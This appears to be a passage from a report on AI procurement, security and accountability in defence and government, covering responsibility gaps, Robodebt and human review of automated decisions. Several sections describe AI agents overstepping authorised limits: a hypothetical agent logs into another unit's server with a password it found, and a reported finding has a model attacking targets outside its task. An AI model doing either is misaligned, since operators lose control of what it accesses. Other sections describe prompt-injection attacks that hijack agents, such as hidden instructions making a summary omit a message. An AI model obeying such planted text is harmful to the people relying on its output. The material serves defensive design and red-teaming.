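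The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than those of 2025, but they can't be used to measure how much models had improved, because concealment was a new condition and the organisers counted attempts differently. They also can't be used to predict how often real attacks succeed. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, while real attackers usually have less information. However, each attack had only one turn to work. Successes also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants had apparently not run out of ideas.

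CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once, though the models differed sharply in robustness and the more capable ones were not uniformly safer. A buyer can reasonably use such results to choose between suppliers, but no model was robust enough to be the only defence. Suppliers have since released newer models, so the ranking is already dated.

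Dziemian and colleagues also tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester who uses attacks developed against a weak model will therefore overestimate a strong model's robustness.

### What robustness costs

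Suppliers often object that robustness reduces accuracy or speed, and the evidence partly supports them. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack, and that systems optimised for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. The buyer usually has to decide which property to favour.

For example, the standard vehicle aid might find 92% of ordinary vehicles and 20% of those with a deceptive pattern, while a hardened version might find 88% and 70%. The hardened version falls below the contract's 90% threshold for ordinary vehicles, and it finds more vehicles overall only if more than about 7% of all vehicles carry the pattern. But the enemy chooses that percentage, and has a strong incentive to raise it once the pattern works.

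The ministry can handle part of the problem outside the model. It can keep the standard aid, have analysts search a sample of unflagged images, and check important sites with a separate sensor. It is important to keep that sensor's data out of the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adding a second kind of data to the same model does not necessarily make it more robust, and that an attacker may be able to deceive it through both.

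Limits outside the model are even more useful for language models. A model that has no means of sending messages can't email a file to a stranger, whatever instructions a document contains. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing systems on the assumption that hidden instructions will sometimes work, for instance by dividing a job between models with different permissions. In the benefits department, one model could read each letter and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as dates and amounts. A second model could look up the claim but would see only the form. A hidden instruction in the letter then couldn't reach the second model, although the claimant could still lie about the amounts.

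The British directive suggests that AI systems may need to be "self-defending and self-monitoring", with little manual interference. This is a lot to expect, because detecting a deceptive input is in general as hard as classifying it correctly. A fixed limit on what the system can do, however, still works if an attack goes undetected.

Such limits also have drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test in which the attacker knows the rules that restrict the agent. Testers record how often attacks get through, how much useful work the agent still does, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much delay the checks add. These measures are sensible, since frequent approval requests, say 200 a day, will either slow the agent down or lead its supervisor to approve everything. The paper leaves open whether the restrictions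 on the agent would hold against a strong adaptive attacker.

### Security terms for a contract

JSP 936 makes guards against security threats compulsory, but only recommends that they cover every threat the project's own analysis has found. A contract can be stricter. For the model that summarises claimants' letters, it might include these terms:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The model may read the letters in one claim at a time. It may not change records, send messages or open other claims. |
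| Input checks | Software shall remove text that a person could not see on the page, and flag passages that appear to address an AI. |
| Fallback mode | If the service fails, or flags more than 3% of a day's letters, investigators shall read the letters themselves. |
| Red-team access | Testers chosen by the department may attack a full copy of the system, with knowledge of its defences, before acceptance and after every model change. |
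| Incident notice | The supplier shall report any successful attack on the same model, at any customer, within 72 hours. |

Limited permissions deserve the most weight because they reduce the harm from attacks nobody has thought of yet. But they don't protect the summary. In the competition's email scenario, a ban on changing the mailbox would have stopped the assistant from marking the message as read, but not from leaving it out of the summary. The department should therefore have somebody read a random sample of letters in full and compare them with the summaries.

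Input checks have the same base-rate problem as the vehicle aid's alerts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 letters contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would miss ten attacks and flag 1,089 letters, of which only about 8% are attacks. A person should therefore read each flagged letter, and a flag should never count against the claimant.

Staff need to be able to carry out the fallback. For letters, failing safe probably means people take over. An attacker who can't fool the model may still be able to trigger the fallback by sending enough suspicious letters, so the department has to keep enough trained investigators or accept a delay.

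The contract has to grant red-team access because a supplier's standard terms may forbid attacks on its service. The Pentagon's proposed evaluation harness would have automated some of this testing, but running it would still have required permission.

The incident clause covers incidents at other customers because attacks transfer well from one customer's system to another's. If a bank discovers that a hidden instruction works on the same model, the department needs to know before its claimants find out. The 72-hour deadline matches the one that US senators have proposed for security incidents on large defence contracts, but a benefits department would have to negotiate its own deadline.

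### Remaining within the authorised task

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it. In September 2026, The Next Web reported a UK AI Security Institute finding that a new model had sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. Buyers now need to require that an agent stay within the task its operator has authorised. Robustness tests don't cover this because the input may be ordinary.

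Suppose the ministry asks an agent to match the vehicles in today's images with those in yesterday's. Yesterday's images are on another unit's server, and somebody has left the password in a shared folder. The agent finds the password, logs in and produces an accurate report. By the usual measures it has succeeded, but it has also entered a system that its operator had no right to access.

The contract could list the systems, data and actions that the task allows, and require the agent to stop and report when it can't finish within them. Testers would then give it jobs that it can't finish without breaking a limit, and count any breach as a failure, however good the final report. As with the images outside the ODD, 299 runs without a breach would support a claim that breaches occur in fewer than 1% of such jobs. That claim wouldn't cover jobs that the testers didn't think of, so the ministry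 should also remove the password.

If staff find an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds, JSP 936 requires them to take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Staff can apply that rule to the agent only if somebody notices the login, and an analyst who receives an accurate report on time has little reason to look for one. The other unit's server should therefore record the login and alert its own staff, because a log kept only by the agent might not show that it had accessed a system it shouldn't have.

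## Responsibility, accountability and the claim that AI leaves a gap

When the other unit learns that an AI agent has logged in to its server, it will ask who is responsible. One person might name the agent that used the password, another the analyst who set the task, and another whoever left the password in a shared folder. They may all be right, because "responsible" has several meanings, which are easier to separate in a graver case. Suppose the vehicle aid marks a farmer's lorry loaded with irrigation pipes as a missile launcher. The analyst has 600 flags to check in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. She reports a launcher, a commander orders a strike, and the strike kills the driver.

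- Causal responsibility belongs to anything that contributed to the outcome. The false flag, the report, the order and even the pipes all did, and none of them need involve a fault.
- Role responsibility is a duty that someone has before the event. The analyst had to check the flag, and the commander had to verify that the target was military.
- Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted badly and deserves criticism for it, as the analyst might if she hadn't looked at the image at all.
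- Legal liability is whatever a court can impose. It doesn't always follow blame. A soldier who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target has usually committed no war crime, while a company may owe damages for a defective product without having been careless.
- Accountability is owed to a forum. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described a relationship in which a person has to explain his conduct to others who can question him, pass judgement and impose consequences.

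A case that involved no AI shows that a person can be accountable without being much to blame. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos (2026) recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. It is hard to blame him much, since all his sources agreed. But he was accountable because he held the role, had made the decision, and answered for it to someone who could have removed him.

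### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so if it hurts somebody, either the maker built it badly or the operator misused it. Matthias argued that this way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that keep learning in use, because neither the maker nor the operator can still predict the machine's behaviour. Society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

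Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom we could punish. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more it chooses for itself, the less they control it. The commander sent it into battle but didn't pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer.

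Put together, the two arguments run as follows:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learning system does.
3. The system itself is not something that anyone can sensibly blame.
4. So nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm it does.
5. Killing in war is permissible only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths.
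6. So armed forces may not use weapons of this kind.

Matthias's conclusion is the fourth step, and Sparrow adds the last two. Almost everyone in the debate accepts the third premise for present systems, so the dispute is mostly about the first, second and fifth.

### Objections and rejoinders

The first premise is less demanding than it looks, because we routinely blame people for harm they could foresee only in general terms. The owner of a dog that has bitten before doesn't know whom it will bite next, but we blame him if he lets it loose in a park.

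Testing provides the same general foresight about AI. Tests of the aid that marks hostile vehicles predict about 495 false alerts a month, so the risk owner can't call these errors unforeseeable, even though she doesn't know which vehicles the aid will wrongly mark. The ministry also has more control than Matthias supposed, because a version it froze for testing doesn't keep learning in service. His argument applies best to systems that change themselves after delivery, and buyers can refuse those.

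A defender of the gap can reply that tests predict only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for, and perhaps nobody imagined a lorry full of pipes. But a competent tester probably should have imagined one when testing an aid meant to work over farmland. Even a competent tester could not be expected to imagine some stranger failures, and for those the second premise would hold.

Another objection is that the person who decided to deploy the system can be blamed. She chose to use a system with known weaknesses, in that place and with that many flags per shift. If that choice was reckless, she deserves blame for the death, even though she never saw the lorry.

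But the choice may have been a good one. Suppose analysts would cause four wrongful strikes a year without the aid and two with it. The risk owner was right to approve the aid and everyone did their job properly, but two strikes still went wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) accept that nobody is to blame in such a case. Similarly, engineers build a bridge to withstand all but the rarest floods, and if they chose that limit properly, nobody is to blame when an exceptional flood destroys it.

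Sparrow's fifth premise is meant to rule out this answer in war, where he thinks respect for the enemy requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Taken strictly, the premise would also forbid much ordinary warfare, since soldiers with rifles kill people through honest and reasonable mistakes. The dead driver's family can reasonably demand that somebody explain the strike, justify it or admit the error, and put it right as far as possible. This accountability doesn't depend on finding a person who deserves blame.

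The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower than the military custom that commanders answer for what their forces do. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A machine has no intent and commits no crime, so the doctrine may not apply when a machine causes the harm. Under the custom, which Ramos followed, an army can relieve an officer of command without proving that anyone committed a crime.

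The last common objection is that responsibility still exists but is spread over many people. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on public officials. In the lorry case, one of the supplier's staff labelled the training images carelessly, and the testers used few pictures of farms. The risk owner signed without asking about farms, the duty officer doubled the analyst's workload, and the analyst hurried. Each fault is small, and each person can point to the other four. Someone who defends the gap claim will say that five minor faults don't justify seriously blaming anyone for a death. That may be true, but each of the five had a duty that somebody could have written down beforehand and checked.

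The argument therefore establishes a gap in blame, but a narrower one than Matthias and Sparrow claimed. It arises when everyone has acted reasonably or when each person's fault is slight. There need not be a gap in role responsibility or accountability, because institutions create both by assigning them. If either is missing, the institution is at fault for not assigning it, rather than machine learning being the cause.

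### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for the kind of human control that would keep people responsible. On their account, a person can control a system without steering it or approving each action.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Tracing differs from traceability, which links an output to data and requirements rather than to a person.

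In the lorry case, the commander uses the aid to find weapons and spare civilians. Investigators could check whether the aid tracks those reasons by changing the image and seeing how it responds. If the flag disappears when they remove the pipes, and appears when they add pipes to the roof of a bus, the aid is responding to long tubes rather than weapons and fails the tracking condition for vehicles of this kind.

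The condition applies to the people as well as the software, so a careful analyst might have corrected the result. If she had seen the irrigation ditches around the lorry and rejected the flag, she and the aid together would have responded to the right reason, but in 48 seconds she didn't see them.

Tracing fails for a different reason. The supplier's engineer, the analyst and the risk owner each met only part of the condition. The engineer knew that the aid had trouble with long loads, but thought of strikes as the army's business. The analyst knew that she would answer for her report, but nobody had told her about this problem. The risk owner had seen only the overall detection rate.

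The two failures need different repairs. Adding a page to the analyst's training would do much to fix the tracing, while fixing the tracking would require new images and perhaps a new model. A system can also pass one test and fail the other. An officer who fires an indiscriminate weapon into a town, knowing exactly what it does, satisfies tracing but not tracking, and he is plainly to blame.

The conditions are incomplete as requirements because they don't specify how much the person has to understand, or whose reasons count when a commander wants speed and the law requires care. But they give an assessor something to look for, which the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't do by itself.

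### When the nearest person takes the blame

People are uncomfortable when nobody is to blame for a harm, and they tend to find someone to blame. John Danaher (2016) argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that the wish to punish somebody persists even when nobody deserves it, which creates a risk of scapegoating. The person closest to the machine is the most likely scapegoat.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish described how a human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve had stuck open while an indicator light led the operators to think it was shut. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France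 Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft.

Sometimes the operator is at fault. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a video on her phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. Only the driver was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had neglected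 her job, but Uber had designed it so that a bored person was the last safeguard.

A clear assignment of duties can produce the same result. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, under which software developers stay fully accountable for code that AI generates. This is pure role responsibility. Its merits are that nobody can blame the tool and that a person has to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. But suppose a developer used to review 200 lines a day, and her manager now expects her to review 2,000. She is still fully accountable for the code, but she has a tenth of the time to read each line.

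### Named people in the British directive

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, has clauses that seem designed to prevent this. It states that people, "as unique moral agents", retain responsibility and accountability for the lawful and ethical use of AI, and that a system's operator isn't solely responsible for its behaviour. The governance chain, meaning the line of officials who oversee the project, must identify a responsible person for each factor that contributes to the outcome, and those people's duties must be clear and agreed. The directive gives the correctness of the training data as an example of such a factor.

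For the vehicle aid, one named person might answer for the labels on the images, another for the choice of test sites, and another for the number of flags per shift. For each agreed context of use, the project must also state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. If the army lends the aid to the emergency services, it must answer both questions again.

The directive also prohibits an accountability gap. When staff divide work between people and AI, they must analyse the division to ensure that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. Naming the people responsible isn't enough to satisfy this rule. A project could name the analyst and still breach it by giving her only 48 seconds per flag, because she would have little control over the system's effects.

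Each of the ministry's main organisations, such as the army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that every AI project there has suitable assurance. When a system moves from development into service, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. The organisations' executive boards must give the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. These arrangements work only while someone competent holds each post.

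The level of approval depends on the ethical risk:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

Applications with "kinetic effects", such as weapons, merit special attention, as do novel or contentious ones. A project can therefore go to a minister on ethical grounds alone, even if its budget is too small to require it.

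The weak point is that projects rate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a wrongful strike would be a severe risk if nobody checked the aid's flags. The project assumes that analysts will catch 95% of the false ones and rates the remaining risk as moderate, so the army approves it instead of the second permanent secretary. If the analysts catch only half, the decision was made at too low a level, and the officials who should have considered it may never have heard of the project. An assessor should therefore ask what the rating would be without human review and what evidence supports the assumed catch rate.

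The forum is also mostly internal. Senior leaders review the risks to reassure ministers and, through them, Parliament. Where AI may affect people's well-being, there must be clearly signposted ways to seek redress. These could help a soldier passed over for promotion because of a personnel system, but the lorry driver's family seems unlikely to find them.

### The American phrase and its uncertain status

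The United States relies on a more flexible formula. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An official told the department's news service that the 2023 update was "a clarification, not a major change".

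The word "appropriate" is deliberately open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no fixed level of judgement suits every case. This flexibility makes sense because a ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, and would be lost if a person had to approve each shot. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without resolving its ambiguity. As a requirement, the phrase names a property but gives no measure or threshold, so a supplier could hardly fail to meet it.

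Other parts of the directive are firmer. It requires realistic testing, and certain autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. These are role responsibilities for identifiable people, but outsiders can't easily check whether anyone has met them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The U.S. Congress has considered a provision requiring the secretary to tell its defence committees about any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reasons.

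The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the vehicle aid. Yet in the lorry case, the aid's mistaken flag started the sequence that killed the driver. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. On that view, the aid would need the same scrutiny as the missile.

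The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum keeps commanders and heads of agencies "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties when they use AI. It also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so these officials answer to their own superiors.

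The human role in targeting may be shrinking. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That promise is stricter than the directive, which doesn't require a person in the loop, but an official's statement is much easier to withdraw than a directive.

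According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Although this wouldn't make "appropriate" any clearer, it would make the rule harder to drop, because the rule is now in a directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite and Hegseth's waiver board can set aside.

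Allies use other words for much the same idea. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, Australia's coalition partners have three official formulations based on a single body of law. The British version is "context-appropriate human involvement", which leaves about as much to judgement as the American one. A supplier selling to several of these countries will learn more from each country's approval process than from its official wording.

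### Impact levels in Canada

Canada ties the human role to a rough measure of a system's impact. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, but not to national security systems. Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

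| Level | Likely effects on people | Human role | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Slight, brief and reversible | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board |

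A system that stopped somebody's benefit would probably reach level III, because a family that can't pay its rent may lose its home. An official would then have to make the final decision. The benefit model only selects claims for investigation, so it might be level II.

The published scoring has the same weakness as the British use of residual risk. A system's level depends on its impact score as a percentage of the maximum, and level III starts above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation measures, such as consultation and data quality checks, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that scores 54% would then drop to level II, so the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. These measures deserve some credit, but they don't make a wrong decision easier for the claimant to reverse.

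Even so, the Canadian scheme commits the government in a way that the word "appropriate" doesn't, because a critic can read the questionnaire, check the answers and argue that a system belongs at a higher level.

### Testing whether a named person can answer for the outcome

The philosophical conditions and the official rules can be combined into a test that a buyer could apply. Blame requires control, so the person needs the authority to stop or change the outcome and enough time to use it. It also requires foresight, so she needs to know how the system fails. Role responsibility requires that somebody named her before the event, and accountability requires a forum. A buyer should therefore look for a named person with authority, information, time and someone to answer to, and ask for evidence of each. This is how the analyst in the lorry case would fare:

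| She needs | Evidence to ask for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Orders that let her reject a flag, and records showing that she has done so | Pass: she may reject any flag |
| Information | The aid's known weaknesses, in her training and on her screen | Fail: nobody told her about long loads |
| Time | The number of flags per shift | Fail: 48 seconds for each |
| Someone to answer to | A body that can see the records, question her and impose consequences | Doubtful: her commander can, but he also wanted targets quickly |

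She doesn't pass the test, so it would be unfair to hold her mainly responsible. The assessor then applies the same test to the duty officer who set the workload and the risk owner who approved the aid. If one of them passes, that person should answer for the strike. If nobody passes, the buyer has found an accountability gap and can close it before the aid enters service.

Time is often the easiest condition to check. War on the Rocks reported roughly 1,000 AI-generated targets for the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Working around the clock, one officer approving them all would have had 86 seconds for each, and ten officers sharing the work would have had a little over 14 minutes. Nobody outside the command knows how many people did the work, and an auditor would need that number before believing that a person had exercised judgement over every target.

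Passing the test shows that a person could fairly answer for the outcome, but whether she will catch the errors depends on how people behave when they review a machine's output all day.

Ramos passes the test fairly easily. He had the authority to hold fire, several sources of information and a commander to answer to, but little time. He argues that AI might have helped him by flagging contradictions between his sources, but that a machine shouldn't make the lethal decision itself because it computes rather than judges. His own story shows the value of having somebody who knew at once that the decision was his. It can't show that people choose targets better than machines do, because human judgement failed that day despite these advantages.

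### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning, so it is a good test of how much of the problem is specific to AI. From 2015, the government compared tax office records of benefit recipients' annual income with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt.

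The arithmetic was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$13,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight of her claim. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total, even though she owes nothing.

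Before Robodebt, officials usually checked such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. In November 2019 it conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way had no lawful basis, and in May 2020 it announced refunds.

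A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left out this advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejects the finding.

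The system did what its designers designed it to do, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply. Senior officials had authority, time and access to the legal advice, but for years no forum held them to account. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled against averaging in individual cases. An appeal would have exposed the method to a more public ruling, but the department didn't appeal and kept using averaging for everybody else. The frontline staff who dealt with distressed callers had the least power to change anything.

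The consequences came late and mostly fell on the institution. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed faced penalties up to dismissal, but the law allowed no penalties for those who had left. The inquiry's remit did not cover ministers. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025 after an independent review.

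Legal changes have come more slowly than the payments. A new Administrative Review Tribunal opened in October 2024, with a panel for cases that raise wider issues and a revived council to look for systemic problems. These should make it harder for a department to keep losing the same argument in private. The Royal Commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. It would give people a clear route to review and explanations in plain language, and would open the rules and algorithms to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. A separate privacy reform requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that significantly affect people. Robodebt's recipients would have learned from such a notice that a computer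 was comparing their income records, but not that the government's own lawyers had doubted the result.

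## Whether human review catches the system's errors

Robodebt removed the officials who had checked each income mismatch by hand, and the obvious remedy is to put a person back. Most requirements for AI in government do this by letting a system flag, rank or recommend as long as somebody can reject the result. However, a reviewer may be present without being able to intervene, or may intervene without improving the outcome. A staff list can show that she is present, and her orders, training and workload can show that she is able to intervene, but only measurement can show that her interventions improve the outcome.

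*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which a department can get around by having a clerk click "approve". Fourteen stress the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which roughly means that the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information. None of the 41 requires a department to test how well people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

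### When review adds errors

Suppose 400 of a system's 10,000 results are wrong. Reviewers catch half of the errors, which leaves 200. They also overturn 3% of the 9,600 correct results, which creates 288 new errors. After review, 488 results are wrong instead of 400.

In general, if e is the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn, then:

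error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

If a system gets 4% of cases wrong, and reviewers catch half of those errors but wrongly overturn 3% of the correct results, the error rate after review is 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.03, or 4.9%. Review helps only if it removes more errors than it adds. This requires ed > (1 − e)f, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of errors reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct results they wrongly overturn. At an error rate of 4%, reviewers must be more than 24 times as likely to reject a wrong result as a correct one. If they overturn 3% of correct results, they must catch more than 72% of the errors. If they catch only half the errors, they can overturn no more than about 2% of correct results.

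| System's error rate | Errors reviewers must catch if they overturn 3% of correct results | If they overturn 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | More than 27% | More than 9% |
| 4% | More than 72% | More than 24% |
| 2% | Impossible | More than 49% |
| 1% | Impossible | More than 99% |

The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it, and the reviewer probably also catches a smaller share of its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

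The formula counts all errors equally, but some usually do more harm than others. If letting a wrong result through does ten times as much harm as overturning a correct one, the reviewers in the example prevented far more harm by catching 200 errors than they caused by adding 288.

Whether review catches errors also depends on which results people review. About 84% of the alerts from the hostile-vehicle version of the aid were false. If analysts reject 90% of the 495 false alerts and 10% of the 95 true ones, about 59 of the 590 alerts are misclassified, compared with 495 without review. But analysts who review only alerts never see the five hostile vehicles that the aid failed to mark. Researchers call this kind of failure an error of omission, and call following wrong advice an error of commission.

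### How people respond to advice from a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

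Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With other factors held constant, the probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could make reviewers more deferential than no course. However, switching measures reliance rather than error, since some of the advice was right. Participants also did poorly in practice rounds without a time limit, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

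Soldiers may be better than the public at rejecting wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for other differences, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, as a buyer would want.

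This is good evidence that over-reliance varies between groups, but not that military training reduces it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and their practice scores were much higher, at 77% correct against 52%. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for every other difference between West Point cadets and the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were counted, so some "rejections" may come from cadets whose first answer was already right.

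Civil servants don't seem to defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked participants to assess teachers using a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In the second experiment, with 904 members of the public, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them wary. The experiments tested whether people trust algorithms more than experts, and a reviewer who trusts both equally could still miss most errors.

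Dutch police officers who used a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, according to *‘Just like I thought’*. Explanations did not affect their trust. Such reviewers would catch errors that contradict their intuition, but they would miss errors that match it and reject correct recommendations that contradict it.

Field evidence is mixed, though more of it is discouraging. Green cites research in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than the London figure, because a judge who overrides the recommendation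 may be weighing facts that the score leaves out and isn't necessarily making an error. By contrast, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes.

### Doctors with a language model

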